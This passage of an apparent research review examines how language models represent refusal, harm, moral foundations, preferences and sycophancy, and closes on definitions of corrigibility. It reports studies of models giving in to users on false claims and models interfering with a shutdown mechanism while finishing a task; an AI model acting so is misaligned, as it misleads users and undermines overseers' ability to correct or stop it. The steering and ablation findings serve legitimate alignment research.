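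Reblitz-Richardson also investigated which information affects refusal in OLMo-3-7B by copying part of the activation from one request into the model's run on a matched request, using 42 such pairs. The smallest part copied was a single harm direction, and the largest was a three-dimensional space of moral content, built from moral stories, fables and ethical judgements. Copying a larger part had more influence on the model's moral judgements, but the influence on refusal stayed at the level the harm direction reached alone. About three-quarters of the input that affected refusal lay outside the moral space.

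This suggests that refusal in OLMo depends on only a small part of what the model represents about right and wrong. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, refusal depended on broad moral content, and the sample was too small to settle the question for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Do different kinds of harm share a direction?

Shah and colleagues found that directions for 55 kinds of harm nearly coincide, but the study contrasted every kind with the same ten harmless prompts, which could itself create a shared direction. Suppose all the harmful prompts differ from those ten by 5 units along a direction for writing style, and each kind also differs by 1 unit along a direction of its own. The squared length of each difference is 5² + 1², or 26, and style contributes 25 of it. The style direction then accounts for about 96% of the total, which passes the study's 95% cut-off, even though the kinds of harm have only their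 style in common.

The categories and classifiers are further reasons for caution. One of the 55 supposed harms was tax planning, and the words that most strongly triggered the weapons classifier included "Halifax" and "spokesman". Because there were only ten prompts for each kind of harm, the classifiers could easily pick up accidental features of the wording.

Removing a direction and training a new probe doesn't settle the question either. Shah and colleagues' new probes still worked, whereas mean AUROC fell to 0.598 in a similar test on the chat models Llorente-Saguer tested. But Shah and colleagues removed the original probe's direction, which can leave a gap between the average harmful and harmless activations. Llorente-Saguer removed the difference in means, which by the LEACE theorem should cause a large drop in AUROC for any concept, however diffuse.

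Matched prompts give better evidence. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) paired each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar topic. For example, they paired a request for a plan to grow illegal cannabis indoors with a request for the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. They built 100 pairs for each of 11 categories of harm and computed the difference in means for each category. They also computed a general harm direction from pairs covering all the categories.

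To find what was specific to a category, they subtracted the part of its difference that lay along the general direction. The remainder might contain only information about the topic, such as the fact that a request concerns money. To test this, they added the remainder to the activations for harmless instructions and asked Zhao and colleagues' question about whether the request could cause harm.

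The remainders for hate, harassment and violence (a single category) and for adult content made the models judge harmless instructions harmful most often. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violations had smaller effects, and those for fraud, malware, economic harm, political campaigning and financial advice had little or no effect. The categories ranked similarly in Gemma, Llama and Qwen, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97. A shared direction therefore leaves out part of what leads a model to judge a request harmful for some kinds of harm, although for others, such as fraud, what affects this judgement may lie mostly along that direction.

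Effects on judgement and refusal did not always match. In Qwen, the remainder for hate, harassment and violence raised the rate of "harmful" judgements by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of harmless requests. The remainder for illegal activity raised the rate of harmful judgements by only 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1% of harmless requests. Counting only refusals would therefore have wrongly ranked the illegal-activity remainder as the stronger signal of harm.

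Park and colleagues also found that the separate parts tend to converge in later layers. Adding a category's remainder at one layer usually moved later layers' activations towards the general harm direction, and by more than adding random directions at right angles to it. As with truth, the number of dimensions therefore depends on the layer, and a count from a late layer could miss distinctions present in earlier ones.

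In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama, Pace and colleagues tracked the directions for seven kinds of harm through the training of the same OLMo model. The directions for violence, drugs and weapons, financial crime and other non-violent crime formed a fairly tight cluster. Those for hate speech and discrimination were further away, and the one for privacy violations was the clearest outlier. The seven directions never merged into one, although post-training moved privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to the general harm direction.

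Some of this arrangement was already present before training, when the model's weights were random and it couldn't have learned anything about harm, so it must partly reflect the words and sentence structures in the prompts. Probes for the seven kinds also had very high AUROCs at that stage. When the researchers used harmless prompts with the same structure as the harmful ones, the untrained model's score fell to near chance, as it should. Studies that compare harmful prompts with unrelated harmless ones may therefore measure how similarly people write about different harms rather than how compactly a model represents harm.

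## Moral values and human preferences

Harm is only part of morality. Many people think it is wrong to betray a friend or burn a flag, even if nobody is injured. A language model might represent all such judgements along a single good–bad axis, a handful of separate directions for values such as fairness and loyalty, or many narrow ones. A commenter under *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* guessed that fewer than ten directions would account for most of the variation in how people rank actions, and that the largest would be general goodness.

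Psychologists have a similar dispute about people. According to moral foundations theory, moral judgement rests on several distinct concerns, usually listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The rival theory of dyadic morality reduces them all to perceived harm.

### Directions for five moral foundations

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the five moral foundations in 14 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, half of them base models and half their chat versions. The researchers used about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each foundation, plus a similar number that break a social convention without being immoral. Each foundation's direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on that foundation's scenarios and on the convention ones.

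They tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In the base models, the median AUROC ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority. An AUROC of 0.61 means that the authority direction ranks an authority post above a non-moral one only 61% of the time, which is weak support for Yu and colleagues' description of the foundations as "highly separable". These figures are probably a little high, because the layer was chosen for how well it separated the same posts. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the moral posts scored below the non-moral ones at a third of the layers, although post-training reduced this to 4%. A probe trained on Reddit posts might do better, since rambling posts are very different from tidy one-sentence scenarios.

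The researchers also built directions from one moral foundation to another and measured how far apart the two foundations' Reddit posts lie along each one. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sanctity and authority posts were 0.82 standard deviations apart, but loyalty and authority posts were only 0.07 apart, even at the best layer. Loyalty and authority were at most 0.27 apart in all 14 models. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, and sanctity was separate from the other foundations in 12.

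By this measure, most of the models distinguish about three groups: care, sanctity, and a cluster of fairness, loyalty and authority. This counts against a single harm axis, but also against the researchers' conclusion that models separate morality into "irreducible" dimensions matching the theory. Small distances are ambiguous, because a model might distinguish loyalty from authority along a direction that the scenarios did not reveal.

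### Moral latents and moral steering

For four of the models, Yu and colleagues used public SAEs to break the foundations into smaller parts. At every fourth layer, they took the ten latents most closely aligned with each foundation's direction. They had GPT-5.1 describe each latent from the web text that activated it most. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, care split into latents for physical suffering and for emotional distress, and authority split into latents for government regulation and for roles in a hierarchy.

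We can't infer from these results how many latents a foundation needs, because the researchers chose the number ten in advance. Some of the latents seem to track a topic more than a value. One authority latent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responds to mentions of governments and national leaders, which can occur without any moral judgement. GPT-5.1 didn't confidently assign any latent to loyalty, which the researchers think is because they searched only 50,000 documents.

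To test steering, the researchers added a moral foundation's direction to the activations, at up to 20% of an activation's typical length, while the model filled in a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the model's score for that foundation changed roughly in proportion to the amount added. This success rate is high partly because they tried every layer and preferred ones with a nearly straight-line response. They also scored each direction only on its own foundation, so a direction that raised all the model's ratings would have passed.

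In 17 of 20 cases, adding the combined direction of the ten latents had a larger effect than adding the foundation's own direction. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding the combined direction also lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge test by up to 3.5 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the foundation directions.

A further experiment gives better evidence that models can separate values. Yu and colleagues steered models along a direction from authority to care and gave them a different questionnaire. Moral psychology predicts that this steering should raise scores for values such as benevolence and lower them for values such as tradition. Scores changed as predicted in 76% of 84 cases, and a general tendency to give higher ratings can't explain why some scores rose while others fell. But the models' descriptions of their political views changed as predicted in only 4 of 14 cases.

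### What the foundations have in common

Separate directions can still share a component. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) looks for one by training a probe for each of six moral foundations, the usual five plus liberty. Each probe was trained to distinguish 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral ones matched for length, structure and topic. The models were base versions of OLMo-2, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and OLMoE, which uses only some of its parts for each token. Almost all the probes separated the sentences nearly perfectly, so the study compares the directions of their weights instead.

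In OLMo-2 1B, the six directions had an average cosine of 0.26 with one another. To find out whether any six probes would give a similar figure, Reblitz-Richardson repeated the analysis with six non-moral concepts, including tense, sentiment and grammaticality:

| Concepts | Neutral sentences | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Six non-moral concepts | Matched to each concept | 0.013 |
| Six moral foundations | Matched to each foundation | 0.26 |
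| Six non-moral concepts | One set shared by all | 0.53 |

The foundations therefore share something that unrelated concepts don't. The last row also shows that comparing unrelated concepts with the same neutral text is enough to create a large shared component, which confirms the worry about Shah and colleagues' harm directions.

The moral component may not be specific to morality. Moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones, and Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether the probes share a representation of emotion. Testing this would require several kinds of emotional but non-moral text, each with its own matched neutral sentences.

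If each direction is the sum of a part common to all six and a part of its own, with all these parts at right angles, then a cosine of 0.26 means that the common part makes up 26% of each direction's squared length. However, this share depends on the method used to find the directions. At the model's first layer, directions from difference in means had an average cosine of 0.41, compared with 0.22 for the trained probes.

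The study also reports that the six directions span five "effective dimensions", the number of components needed to cover 90% of the variation among them. Five is the maximum possible, because the study first subtracts the directions' average. Reblitz-Richardson points out that six random directions would also give five, so the result only rules out a complete collapse onto one moral axis. The choice of labels similarly limits Yu and colleagues' count of five foundations.

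Two other results suggest that the model's activations for moral text aren't naturally organised by the six foundations. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped the 7B model's activations for moral sentences without using the labels, the groups barely matched the foundations, scoring at most 0.032 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Directions fitted on a separate set of published scenarios also had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the original directions for the same foundations. The two datasets' care directions, for example, were less similar than directions for different foundations usually were within one dataset. Noise may account for much of this, since there were only five published scenarios per foundation, but so may differences in how the two sets are written.

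The foundations also explain little of how the models represent moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony, which sets care against authority. Reblitz-Richardson fitted a direction for each of the 15 pairs of foundations and measured how much of its squared length lay in the plane of the two foundations involved. The average was 11.8%, compared with 4.4% for planes of unrelated foundations. Using all six foundations instead of two added little. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the remainder as a representation of moral conflict, but says that much of it probably comes from writing style, since the dilemmas are short stories and the original sentences are plain statements.

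These results don't suggest that moral values are more scattered than truth. Ying and colleagues found ordinary cosines near zero between most of their probes for different kinds of truth, yet some of those probes transferred almost perfectly. The studies used different models and fitting methods, so we can't rank the two concepts by these cosines. But a cosine of 0.26 isn't evidence that a moral probe would fail on a new foundation. A direct test would train one probe on five foundations and try it on the sixth.

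These probes also detect only whether a text concerns a value such as fairness, not whether the conduct it describes is good or bad. A story about an honest referee concerns fairness as much as one about a cheat does. To find a general good–bad axis, researchers would have to test whether the same direction separates fair acts from unfair ones and loyal acts from disloyal ones. The stronger evidence for such an axis comes from fine-tuning experiments that find a shared direction for misaligned behaviour.

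### From abstract values to concrete cases

A value also has to apply at different levels of abstraction. The definition "Curiosity is the desire to learn" and a story about children deciphering an old diary are both about curiosity, but they share almost no words. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one direction can represent a value in both kinds of text, using ten values: patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest. Satiety and rest are hardly moral, but they help to show whether the method works for values in a broader sense.

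For each value, the researchers collected 800 short passages of abstract discussion, half of them about the value. GPT-4o rated every word from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in six language models, which add to the residual stream. The models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families.

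In all six models, each value's probe gave higher scores to concrete stories about that value than to stories about other values. The probes also detected their values in the models' written analyses of a situation. This suggests that each value has a direction that works for both definitions and examples. The stories are stronger evidence than the analyses, because the prompt told the models to analyse the situation "only from the perspective of human-value". A model following that instruction may simply name the value, which an abstract probe should easily detect.

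Zhang and colleagues then steered the models along the probe directions. In one story, a baker adds an extra bun to soldiers' orders because his own son is in the service. Qwen3-8B normally answers no when asked whether the story is related to patriotism, but adding the patriotism direction changed its answer to yes. Steering also affected the models' choices between two actions, but it had no clear effect on whether they judged abstract passages to be about a value.

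Steering may have had little effect on the abstract judgements because the models were already nearly certain about them. This is a simpler explanation than Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that abstract values act as "stable anchors" that resist steering. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds of answering yes, a probability of 50% rises to 88%, but a probability of 99% rises only to 99.9%. The researchers removed the most clear-cut stories from the concrete tests, so steering had more room to change the answers there than in the abstract test. They acknowledge that the abstract judgements were polarised. A fair comparison would use equally uncertain passages at both levels.

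*BACH-V* provides evidence that language models can represent a single value fairly compactly across levels of abstraction. It doesn't show that human values have ten dimensions, because the researchers chose the ten values themselves.

### Four components of preference training

Another approach starts with people's preferences instead of a list of values. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, studied what changes when developers train a model towards preferred behaviour. The experiment used 80 pairs of responses in which people had preferred one to the other. Chaudhury copied the activations at one layer of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B into the base model and measured the effect on log P(preferred) − log P(rejected).

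At layer 9, copying the full activations gave an average effect of 160.3. Chaudhury then used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the tuned activations vary most. Copying only the part of the activations along the top four directions gave an effect of 161.6. According to the paper's text, these four directions account for about 15% of the variance.

A small share of the variance can produce the whole effect because variance measures how much activations move, while the effect depends on how strongly later layers respond to movement in each direction. Suppose the activations have a variance of 85 along x and 15 along y, and the output depends only on y. Copying y alone then reproduces the full effect with 15% of the variance, while copying x, which has the other 85%, reproduces none of it. In a real model, the remaining variance could also be spread over hundreds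 of directions whose small effects cancel out.

Variance is a poor measure of how compactly a model represents a concept, because the concept can depend on a direction along which activations hardly vary, and high variance along a direction may reflect only differences in a text's topic or length.

The 15% figure is doubtful, because the paper's table of results gives a "variance ratio" of 0.986 for the same four components. If that means they hold 98.6% of the variance, they reproduce nearly the whole activation, so it is unsurprising that they also reproduce the effect.

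The four components also don't isolate what preference training changed, because Chaudhury decomposed the tuned model's activations instead of the difference between the tuned and base models' activations. The tuned model's activations represent everything about the text, and the two models share most of their knowledge of language, so the largest components may have little to do with preferences.

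The size of the effect is another reason for caution. If the logarithms are natural, a change of 160 multiplies the odds of the preferred response by about 10⁷⁰. Log probabilities add up over a response, so an intervention that damages the model's predictions will lower the total more for a longer response. If the rejected responses were longer on average, damage alone could raise the score. Copying four components of the base model's own activations would test this explanation. With one pair of small models and 80 examples, the experiment can't establish that preference training in general is low-dimensional.

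### Principal components of human preferences

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores each response on how much people would like it. Typically, the score is a weighted sum of the reward model's final activations, so it measures position along a single direction. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked whether several directions would capture preferences better. They took 550,000 pairs of responses and subtracted the activation for the rejected response from the activation for the preferred one. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which these differences vary most, and used each direction as a separate scoring rule.

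With activations from a 2-billion-parameter reward model, the largest component was as accurate as a conventionally trained direction on a general benchmark (73.5% against 73.3%). Other components did much better on particular qualities:

| Quality | Trained single direction | Best of 100 components |
|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% |
| Storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1% | 88.1% |
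| Humour | 69.0% | 96.4% |

Most of the best components were among the first 40 of 2,048, and combining more than about 100 brought little further improvement. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* cites this study and Chaudhury's as evidence that a few dimensions capture most of what people prefer.

PCA can't support that conclusion, because it hardly uses the preferences. Like the method behind Vicidomini's truth axis, it ignores which item in a pair comes first. Reversing a preference turns the difference z into −z, but PCA uses the products zzᵀ, which stay the same. The components describe how the responses in the dataset differ from each other, and apart from the step that subtracts the average difference, they would be the same if someone had chosen every preferred response by tossing a coin. The preferences otherwise matter only later, when the researchers choose which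 components to use and in which direction.

Luo and colleagues argue mathematically that PCA approximates preference learning, but their argument assumes that the differences average zero. Under that assumption, no linear reward can achieve a lower training loss than assigning a 50% probability to each option. This follows from the reasoning behind the LEACE theorem, which is that no choice of weights improves on a constant guess when the two averages are equal.

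The largest component probably works well because the activations came from a reward model, which had already been trained to separate good responses from bad ones. That separation may have become the main way its activations vary. The choice of the other components may not matter much either. Given five labelled examples of what a user wants, a weighted combination of 100 components had an average accuracy of 90.0% on these finer qualities, but 100 random directions reached 84.8%. The levelling-off near 100 is therefore better evidence of how many directions the method needs than of how many dimensions human preferences have.

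Pooling people's judgements can also hide dimensions. Suppose everyone likes helpful answers, but half like jokes and the other half dislike them equally. The two groups' scores are then helpfulness + humour and helpfulness − humour. Their average is helpfulness alone, so a reward fitted to everyone's judgements would have no humour component, although describing the people takes two dimensions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the largest component in Luo and colleagues' study as following the majority preference. If so, that component's good overall accuracy reflects how much people agree on average, not how simple any one person's values are.

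## Deference: flattery, obedience and acceptance of correction

Training a model on what people prefer can also teach it to please them, because people often prefer answers that agree with their own views. Pleasing people is one form of deference, but the word covers at least four behaviours, and a model can show any of them without the others:

| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Changing an answer to match the user | A user says that 18 − 12 is 5. The model would normally answer 6, but it says 5. |
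| Praising the user | The model calls the same user brilliant, then says that the answer is 6. |
| Following instructions | The user asks for the answer in Spanish, and the model replies "seis". |
| Accepting correction or shutdown | Engineers retrain the model to flatter less, and it does nothing to prevent them. |

A model can carry out its task obediently and still resist being turned off. Following instructions is easy to confuse with accepting shutdown because "stop" is itself an instruction. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task.

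Flattery and acceptance of correction also don't always occur together. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes developers who give an AI the goal of producing responses that users approve of, then realise after release that this has made it too sycophantic. To fix this, they need the AI to accept a new goal, but its eagerness to please users doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Engaging with a view without yielding to it

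A model can be warm towards users and still disagree with them. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who likes a poem the model considers bad. If the model says it understands the poem's appeal but sees important flaws, it engages with the user's view and keeps its own judgement. If it simply says it likes the poem, it defers to the user without engaging with their view.

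Common tests of sycophancy also count receptive wording as sycophantic, because they look for validation, indirect wording, a positive tone and acceptance of the user's framing. Isley and colleagues had a language model rewrite Reddit comments that told people they were in the wrong in a personal conflict, so that the comments were more receptive. The rewrites kept the original verdict in 97.9% of cases but scored as much more sycophantic on the tests.

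The researchers measured yielding separately by comparing a model's verdict when the user told the story with its verdict on a neutral third-person version. A case scores 1 if the model blames the user less in the user's own telling, 0 if it blames the user more and 0.5 if the verdict is the same. An average of 0.5 means no overall deference. If the model gives the same verdict in 80 of 100 cases, blames the user less in 16 and blames the user more in 4, the average is 0.56.

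Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.47 normally and 0.56 when the researchers prompted it to be more receptive. When it wrote its reply first and then revised only how it expressed its judgement, it scored 0.48, although the reply was much more receptive than before. Gemini 3.7 Flash showed the same pattern.

Isley and colleagues measured behaviour, not activations, but their results suggest that a sycophancy direction may represent warmth if the sycophantic examples used to build it are also warmer than the others.

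### Agreement, truth and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared agreement with a user's false claim, agreement with a true claim, and praise. They used simple arithmetic and factual statements and kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no view. They then computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour.

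In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers (cosine similarity of about 0.99). The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. Adding the sycophantic direction made the model agree with more false claims but hardly changed how often it agreed with true ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model represents the two kinds of agreement separately.

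However, the same results could come from a model that represents only agreement and truth. Suppose one coordinate is 1 if a reply agrees with the user and −1 if it disagrees, and another is t if the reply is true and −t if it is false:

| Reply | Activation |
|---|---|
| Agrees, true (genuine agreement) | (1, t) |
| Agrees, false (sycophantic agreement) | (1, −t) |
| Disagrees, true | (−1, t) |
| Disagrees, false | (−1, −t) |

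If all four kinds are equally common, the difference between genuine agreement and everything else points along (1, t), and the corresponding difference for sycophantic agreement points along (1, −t). The cosine between these directions is (1 − t²)/(1 + t²), which falls from 0.99 at t = 0.07 to 0.07 at t = 0.93. The directions would therefore separate just as they do in Qwen if the model computed in its middle layers whether the reply was true. The same arithmetic applied to truth in affirmative and negated sentences.

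This simpler model also explains the selective steering. When t is 1, adding (1, −1) pushes the model towards agreeing and towards saying something false. Both pushes favour agreement if the user is wrong, but they cancel out if the user is right, because agreeing then means saying something true. On this account, sycophantic agreement needs only one dimension beyond truth.

Ying and colleagues' ordinary truth probes did barely better than chance on sycophantic lies, which is one reason to doubt this account. Researchers could test it by checking whether a truth direction found using plain statements falls in the plane spanned by Vennemeyer and colleagues' two agreement directions.

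The evidence that praise is separate is stronger. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with the directions for both kinds of agreement at every layer, and adding it made the model praise users more but had little effect on agreement. The geometry was similar in four other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. If a single direction for wanting to please produced both flattery and false agreement, the praise and false-agreement directions should overlap much more.

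### Giving in on facts and on opinions

Sycophantic agreement may itself divide into several kinds. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. In the factual conversations, the assistant corrected a false claim and the user pushed back. In the others, the assistant declined to endorse a strong opinion and the user pushed back. The researchers trained probes to tell whether the model gave in, then tested each probe on both kinds:

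| Model | Training data | AUROC on facts | AUROC on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |

The probes transferred well in Gemma but poorly in Llama, and steering gave similar results. In Gemma, the difference-in-means directions for facts and opinions had a cosine of 0.84, and steering with either one worked about as well on the other kind as on its own. In Llama, the cosine was −0.11. Steering with Llama's opinion direction could change the rate of giving in on opinions by 59 percentage points, while steering with its factual direction changed that rate by only 19.

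In Llama, a single probe trained on both kinds still had an AUROC of 0.92 on each. As with truth in different subjects, one direction can detect both kinds if the training data include both.

The difference between the models might partly reflect how they word their replies, because Baez and colleagues read the activations after the model had finished replying. If Gemma concedes facts and opinions in similar words while Llama uses different words for each, the probes could show this pattern even if the same process leads both models to give in. The researchers controlled for the topic, the length of the conversation and the wording of the pushback, but they acknowledge that other differences probably remain.

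They also found that steering Llama with two separate directions instead of one combined direction cut the lowest rate of giving in from 11% to 9% for facts and from 14% to 7% for opinions. But an equal mix of the two is roughly the combined direction, so a search over all mixtures should do at least about as well as the combined direction alone. The improvement on opinions is large enough to be interesting, but the improvement on facts is weak evidence that Llama needs two dimensions.

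### Where the signal sits

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) searched the attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, for the signal that a model is about to abandon a correct answer. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, then replied with something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?"

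A probe on Gemma's residual stream identified sycophantic cases with 99.6% accuracy at layer 15. Among the attention heads, only a small group, mostly in the middle layers, gave accurate probes. Genadi and colleagues then steered different parts of the models away from sycophancy and measured how often a correct first answer became incorrect:

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
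| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Prompt telling the model to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Random directions in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe directions in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

Steering the heads worked best, but the residual stream must also have a direction that works equally well. Llama adds a weighted sum of its heads' outputs to the residual stream, so adding a fixed vector to each of several heads in one layer is equivalent to adding one fixed vector to the residual stream just after them. The residual probe failed to find that vector, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best direction for reading a concept can be a poor one for steering it. The equivalence also means that the number of heads steered is not a count of dimensions.

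The steered replies also show that a model can sound deferential without changing its answer. In one example, Gemma had correctly answered that *Tyrannosaurus* lived closer in time to humans than to *Stegosaurus*. When the user objected, the unsteered model apologised and reversed its answer. The steered model also apologised and told the user they were right to question it, but repeated the correct answer.

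Genadi and colleagues also tested a "truthful" direction from earlier work. Steering Gemma along it improved both first and second answers but did little to stop the model from abandoning correct ones. The truthful and sycophancy directions were slightly opposed, with a mean cosine of −0.22 across heads. Cosines alone are weak evidence, but the steering results suggest that resisting pressure involves more than representing the truth, as we would expect if agreement with the user has its own direction.

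### Sufficient and redundant at once

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) divided sycophancy by motive instead of topic. They had Gemma-2-9B play three characters: one who agrees to keep relationships warm, one who flatters to win approval and one who yields to avoid conflict. These three and a neutral character responded to the same 948 situations, such as a doctor praising a patient who has unspoken doubts about her treatment. For each situation, the researchers subtracted the model's activation as the neutral character from its activation as each of the other three.

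Linear probes identified the characters perfectly from layer 14 onwards, while a language model that saw only the replies was right 57.8% of the time. However, each character had its own system prompt, so the activations could simply reflect which prompt the model had read. When the researchers replaced the characters with situations designed to bring out each motive, probes were still 96.7% accurate, but the researchers say this may reflect patterns in the text of the situations.

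The characters' shifts away from the neutral character were also similar. The cosines between their average shifts ranged from 0.63 to 0.87, and one direction, which Jain and colleagues call a shared sycophancy direction, accounted for about 40% of the variance.

Some of this overlap would appear with any three characters, because the researchers measured all the shifts from the same baseline. If two characters' activations a and b and the baseline n have equal length and are at right angles to one another, a − n and b − n have a cosine of 0.5. Only the excess over roughly 0.5 suggests that the sycophantic characters share something. The researchers also included a blunt character who never flatters or yields, but they compared only its replies, not its activations. If its activations shifted in the same direction, the direction would not be specific to sycophancy.

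To test whether a few directions could produce the behaviour, Jain and colleagues took the eight directions along which a character's shifts varied most at layer 18. They projected the character's average shift onto these directions and added the result while the model played the neutral character. On average, this reproduced 0.98 of the full change in behaviour for the approval-seeker, 0.86 for the warm character and 0.40 for the conflict-avoider. For the last two, the standard deviation across situations was about 2.3, so the effect was often far too small, far too large or in the wrong direction.

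The researchers approximated one average shift by projecting it onto eight directions. This produced a single vector, which they added in every situation, so steering along one direction, not eight, was enough to induce the approval-seeker's behaviour fairly reliably.

Removing the directions had little effect. Even when the researchers deleted 32 directions, the change in the model's next-token predictions stayed below 7% of the change from zeroing the whole layer, after correcting for the effect of random directions. At layer 18, where adding the directions worked, the figure was below 0.3%.

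A direction can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary. Suppose the neutral character is at (0, 0), the flatterer is at (1, 1), and the model flatters whenever x + y is above 0.5. Adding 1 to x makes the neutral character flatter, but deleting x from the flatterer leaves y = 1, which is still above the threshold. With the threshold of 1.5 from the earlier refusal example, deleting x would stop the flattery. The activations are the same in both cases, so the result of an ablation depends on how later layers use the signal as well as on how many directions carry it.

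The researchers deleted the directions only at the last token, so Gemma's later layers could still get the signal from the character's description in the system prompt.

But the redundancy may be smaller than the 7% figure suggests, because zeroing a whole layer disrupts a model far more than a change of character would. If zeroing the layer changed the predictions by 10 units, and switching from the flatterer to the neutral character changed them by 0.5, then removing all of the flattery would score only 5%. A score below 7% could therefore occur whether the flattery was almost intact or entirely gone. Counting how many replies remained sycophantic would show which had happened.

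A separate probing experiment gives better evidence of redundancy. The researchers removed ten directions at layer 18, then trained a new probe. It correctly classified between 29% and 41% of the examples for each of the three sycophantic characters, close to the 33% expected from guessing among them, but it still classified every neutral example correctly. The ten directions therefore contained most of the information that distinguishes the three characters from one another, while information that separates them from the neutral character was also present outside those directions.

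### Sycophancy in SAE latents

Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, used an SAE for layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B to break sycophancy down into latents. They rewrote neutral replies three times, making them more sycophantic each time, and kept the latents whose average activity never fell from one version to the next. They did the same in the opposite direction. The latents they found include one for formal honorific greetings, one for submissive actions in role-play and one whose automatic label refers to lists in German and Russian.

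The number of latents that pass this test doesn't measure how compact sycophancy is. Four randomly ordered averages will be in rising order one time in 24, so about 2,700 of the SAE's 65,536 latents could pass by chance in each direction. Latents that never become active also pass, because their average never falls. Steering is a better test of which latents matter, and Bohacek and colleagues report that steering with their latents reduced sycophancy more than the other methods they tried. But they scored replies on validation, indirectness and framing, three of the measures that Isley and colleagues found to penalise receptive disagreement, so part of the improvement could be a colder tone.

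### What corrigibility means

Corrigibility is about whether people can control a system, not whether it pleases them. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose making corrigibility a model's only overriding goal. Such a model would try to help its principal (the person or group in charge of it) to understand, correct and control it. It would accept shutdown, point out its own flaws and ask for advice before doing anything irreversible.

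Potham and Harms's examples show how corrigibility in their sense differs from both helpfulness and plain obedience. An agent told to throw away all the food in a pantry donates the edible cans to a food bank. They count this as a failure because the agent was pursuing its own goal. Another agent, told to draw cats, does so but also warns that this will use up art supplies and asks whether there is a cheaper way. A merely obedient agent would draw the cats without the warning. An agent that refuses to write Holocaust denial also fails their test, so corrigibility can conflict directly with avoiding harm.

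Max Harms has also proposed a provisional formula for corrigibility, often summarised as empowerment times low impact:

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

Here π is the AI's policy, π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, and V is the principal's values. Empowerment is the increase in the principal's power compared with π₀. The second factor measures how similar the principal's values would be under the two policies, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). "Low impact" therefore means low impact on the principal's values, not on the world in general.

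Harms uses the example of a queen to explain power. She values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and she orders pizza 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. If her servants always bring what she orders, the expected value of her meal is 70. If her orders had come from someone with random tastes, the expected value would be 13.3, the average value of the three foods. Her power is the difference, about 57. If the servants ignore her orders and read her body language to work out what she wants, she gets pizza every time, but her power is zero because her orders no longer affect what she eats.

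The similarity factor is meant to stop an AI from scoring highly by brainwashing people. A policy that raises the principal's power by 30 with a similarity of 0.9 scores 27, while one that raises it by 50 with a similarity of 0.2 scores 10.

Harms considers the formula badly flawed. It would discourage an AI from teaching someone philosophy, since that might change their values, and from protecting them against manipulation by others. A better version would have to say which changes to a person's values are legitimate. Deciding that requires value judgments, which makes it harder to argue that corrigibility has a simple core.

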